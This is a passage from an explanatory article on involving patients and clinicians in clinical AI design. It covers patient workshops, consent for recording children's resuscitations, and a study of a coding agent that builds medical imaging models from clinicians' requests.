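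| Risk in plain words with next steps, instead of a number | A figure that doctors can compare with a threshold |
| No prediction when the model cannot make a reliable one | Coverage of every patient, and help with some difficult cases |
| Explanations in layers, so that people choose how much to learn | A single screen that is quick to build and test |
| Emotional safeguards, because the tool predicts their own risk of death | Some speed in a busy department |

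The first change is to the model's objective. The doctor wants to know whether the patient can go home, and a manager may want the bed. The patient also needs to know what to do if their ankles swell at home on Sunday. A model trained to predict deaths can't provide that guidance, so the developers might need a new label and new data as well as a friendlier interface.

A tool that describes risk in words still uses a threshold. If it tells everyone with less than a 5% chance of dying within a month that their risk is low, somebody has chosen the 5%. Patients could reasonably ask to help choose it, since they are the ones who would spend an unnecessary night in hospital or a dangerous night at home.

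Patients' request that a model withhold unreliable predictions is probably the hardest to accept. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of 700 patients and for 30% of another 300 whose cases are unusual. If it gives a prediction for everyone and doctors always follow it, they make 125 wrong decisions. If it withholds predictions for the 300, it causes 35 wrong decisions, and doctors decide the unusual cases alone. The total is then 95 if they get 20% of those cases wrong, and 155 if they get 40% wrong. Withholding predictions therefore reduces errors only where doctors do better than the model on the cases where its predictions are unreliable.

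The developer would also have to report that the tool gives no answer for three patients in ten. These patients are likely to differ from most people in the training data, so the tool might fail to give an answer most often for minorities and people with rare conditions. No answer is still better for them than a confident mistake, but it would be unfair to call the tool a success without saying whom it leaves out.

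Some of these conflicts would disappear if doctors and patients had separate screens. But a doctor might want to see an uncertain estimate, labelled as uncertain, that the patients would rather nobody saw. And if a patient chooses not to learn their risk, the doctor may still have to explain why the patient should stay in hospital.

All 11 participants in the workshop were patients, so it did not have to settle such arguments. The Geneva workshops on transparency had mixed patients with clinicians and developers. Having only patients in the room probably made it easier for them to speak, but it also meant that nobody had to defend the emergency doctor's need for a quick answer. The designs now go back to the project. The patients warned that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often stop patients' ideas from reaching the finished tool.

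### Whether 11 volunteers can speak for patients

Eleven people can be enough to show that a design lacks something, but they may miss less common needs. If one patient in five has a particular need, a random group of 11 has a 91% chance of including at least one person who has it. If one in 20 has it, the chance is 43%. These volunteers were also not a random group, because people who are very ill, care for a spouse or dislike computers are less likely to take an online course and then give up two days.

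A group this small can't decide a trade-off for everyone else. The two groups' agreement is encouraging, but they were not fully independent, because both had taken the same course and followed the same principles.

A tool that advises patients has some wider support. AI4HF, a European heart failure project, involved more than 200 people in its first two years, according to the European Society of Cardiology. AlphaGalileo, a research news service, reports that patients in the project's working groups wanted advice about problems such as breathlessness, not just another calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death. The groups also concluded that there is no typical heart failure patient, which is a reason for caution about anybody who claims to represent them all.

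For *Patient Perspectives Towards Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure Care*, Suepiantham and Katira (2025) surveyed 110 patients at a follow-up clinic in England and found mixed attitudes towards AI. They approached consecutive patients, so their sample should include more people with no special interest in the subject. A survey like this could test whether most patients share the workshop's more unusual ideas, such as preferring no prediction to an uncertain one.

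For *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026) interviewed researchers from 12 federally funded American projects. Some groups of patients were underrepresented, and participation in group sessions could be limited. Developers could not always act on patients' feedback, and projects lacked the staff to work through it. Low use of the finished patient-facing technology was another problem. A tool that suits 11 well-prepared volunteers might also get little use, much as Dutch GPs neglected alerts that other GPs had helped to design.

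Patients also have no organization that can bargain for them the way the union does for some of HCA's nurses. If the project team drops patients' ideas, the patients can complain but can't hold anyone to an agreement.

### Recording children's emergencies

Some patients, such as children being resuscitated, could not attend a workshop. A growing number of hospitals record attempts to resuscitate children, and AI systems use the video and sound to document treatment, assess the team and train new models. In a position paper that draws on published research and contains no new data, De Masi and colleagues argue that the design of these systems largely leaves out the interests of clinicians, parents and children.

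These three groups want different things. Clinicians can learn from the footage but fear that others will use it to judge decisions they made in seconds. Some parents find live video reassuring, while it may remind others of the worst day of their lives. A three-year-old can't object, and might discover at 18 that a company trained a product on the recording.

This also matters to developers for a technical reason. In a study that De Masi and colleagues cite, staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when somebody was watching and 1.48 times when nobody was. A model trained on recordings may therefore learn how people behave in front of a camera rather than how they usually behave.

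De Masi and colleagues propose that hospitals record first and contact the family within 48 hours. Parents would then make separate decisions about whether staff could use the footage to review the case, to teach and to develop AI. The strictest setting would apply until they answered. Clinicians would control the footage by default, and families would have a way to see it. Parents, and young people where appropriate, would help govern the system.

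Developers would lose data under this plan. If a hospital records 100 emergencies, 50 families reply and 40 agree to AI development, the model has 40 cases to learn from, probably including few in which the child died. Missing those cases is a serious loss for a tool meant to prevent deaths. But two days is very soon to ask, and a hospital could recover some cases by asking again months later. Clinicians' control and parents' access could also conflict, since parents who suspect a mistake will especially want to see the footage that the team is most anxious about.

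### From a clinician's request to a model

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that developers make many of the decisions about a model while writing its code, rather than in discussion with others. Coding agents could give clinicians more influence over those decisions. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues describe a prototype in which an agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, builds a model from a request in ordinary language. They published the study in April and revised it in November.

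The researchers tested the system on 12 medical imaging tasks. It built models to diagnose skin lesions, find fractures in children's wrists, outline the heart and lungs on X-rays, and detect a pneumothorax. The image sets used for development ranged from 105 hip X-rays to more than 86,000 chest X-rays.

The clinician first discusses the problem with the agent, which can inspect the data and warn, for instance, that there are too few cases. The agent is not allowed to start building until the clinician enters a set phrase. It then turns the request into a specification that includes the clinical aim, the kind of error to avoid and one main measure of success. The clinician can approve or change the specification.

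After that, the agent works alone. It trains a first model, changes the code, trains again for a fixed time and compares the results on data reserved for this purpose. It keeps the change if the main measure has improved and otherwise goes back to the previous version. After a fixed number of rounds, it runs the best model on test images it has never used. It also writes a manual in plain language, and the clinician gets an email.

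So the agent proposes the objective, and its later work depends on that choice because it is instructed to optimise only the main measure. In one fracture experiment, the request stressed that the model should miss fewer fractures. The agent raised sensitivity considerably, while positive predictive value fell from 96% to 94%. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off. If positive predictive value had fallen to 50%, they might have wanted to decide themselves, but a busy clinician could easily approve a plan without noticing that it allows such a large drop.

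### The chest drain problem

Zhao and colleagues call the models' performance competitive across the 12 tasks. The most interesting result concerns detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model can score well by learning to spot drains, but it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

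A clinician warned the agent about this in a request. The agent gave the model a balanced mix of patients with and without drains, and trained it to ignore features that reveal a drain. After accounting for the true diagnosis, the link between the model's score and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07, where 0 means no link. The new model also had a better AUROC for X-rays without drains at every hospital or data source tested.

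In an experiment on another collection of X-rays, the improvement was smaller. About a tenth of the patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, but they accounted for 60% of the false alarms. The agent reduced their share to 31%. By these figures, patients with a drain were about 13 times as likely to get a false alarm as those without one before the change, and about four times as likely after it.

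Six clinicians also tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All six found communication efficient and agreed that the agent understood their clinical goals. Their feedback included a warning that models built this way need extensive outside testing before clinical use. Six people's impressions are weak evidence of whether other clinicians would get a good model, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

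The researchers also acknowledge that the agent combined known techniques and did not invent new ones, so it may do much worse on problems with no established solution. Most of the data came from public collections, which are tidier than a hospital's own records. They do not think the study proves that clinicians can now develop clinical AI independently.

### The work that remains

A coding agent could make it much easier to turn a clinician's suggestion into a revised model. In the British research groups that Henkin and colleagues studied, a clinician who suggested a change might not see the result until a later meeting. With an agent, the clinician could describe the change in the evening and look at a new model the next day.

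But developers and clinicians can also disagree because they value different things in a tool, as Mingels and colleagues found, and not only because they use different words. Taking the developer out of the conversation ends that argument without showing who was right. The developers in Zurich had good reasons to resist some of what doctors wanted. Zhao and colleagues' agent is instructed to point out such problems, but the clinician can overrule it.

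The agent's goal also comes from whoever is using it. Duke's intensive care leaders could have described their heart attack alert to an agent and had a working version within days, without meeting any emergency doctors. It would have closely matched what the leaders wanted, but the emergency doctors would still have had no reason to use it. When a tool takes a year and a large team to build, somebody at least has time to object.

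Lower development costs could also help people with less power. If a manager has paid for a model that predicts discharges but a nurse wants one that predicts falls, the nurse could build a first version and show that it works. The nurse would still need access to patients' records, which managers also control.

People who know how the data came about still need to check it. The agent dealt with chest drains because a clinician had mentioned them, and Zhao and colleagues say the experiment does not show that the agent can find unknown shortcuts. For most of the X-rays, the drain labels came from a second model that the agent had also built, not from a person. In the British project on a rare lung disease, the team found the misleading diagnostic code because a data scientist distrusted a very good result. A program that keeps every change that improves its main measure could easily have kept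 that diagnostic code.

Then somebody has to connect the tool to the health record, prepare staff to use it, and maintain it, as the Sepsis Watch team did. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) describes a cardiologist who used an AI coding tool to build a working app for patients in a week, then wrote an article about what the demonstration had left out.

Other clinicians are likely to try building their own software. *The Future Is Prompted*, a webinar from the medical imaging society SIIM, introduces its audience to building health care apps by prompting. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 151 health care leaders, 70% of whom had already found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. If a hospital's staff built 100 small tools and each needed two hours of checks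 a month, the checks would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

Responsibility for mistakes is also less clear. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. A radiologist who builds a pneumothorax model with an agent and uses it on patients would be both doctor and developer. If that radiologist moves to another hospital, the old department may have nobody who knows which X-rays the model was trained on or when it last passed a check. A hospital could reasonably forbid using such a model on patients until a second person agrees to maintain it.
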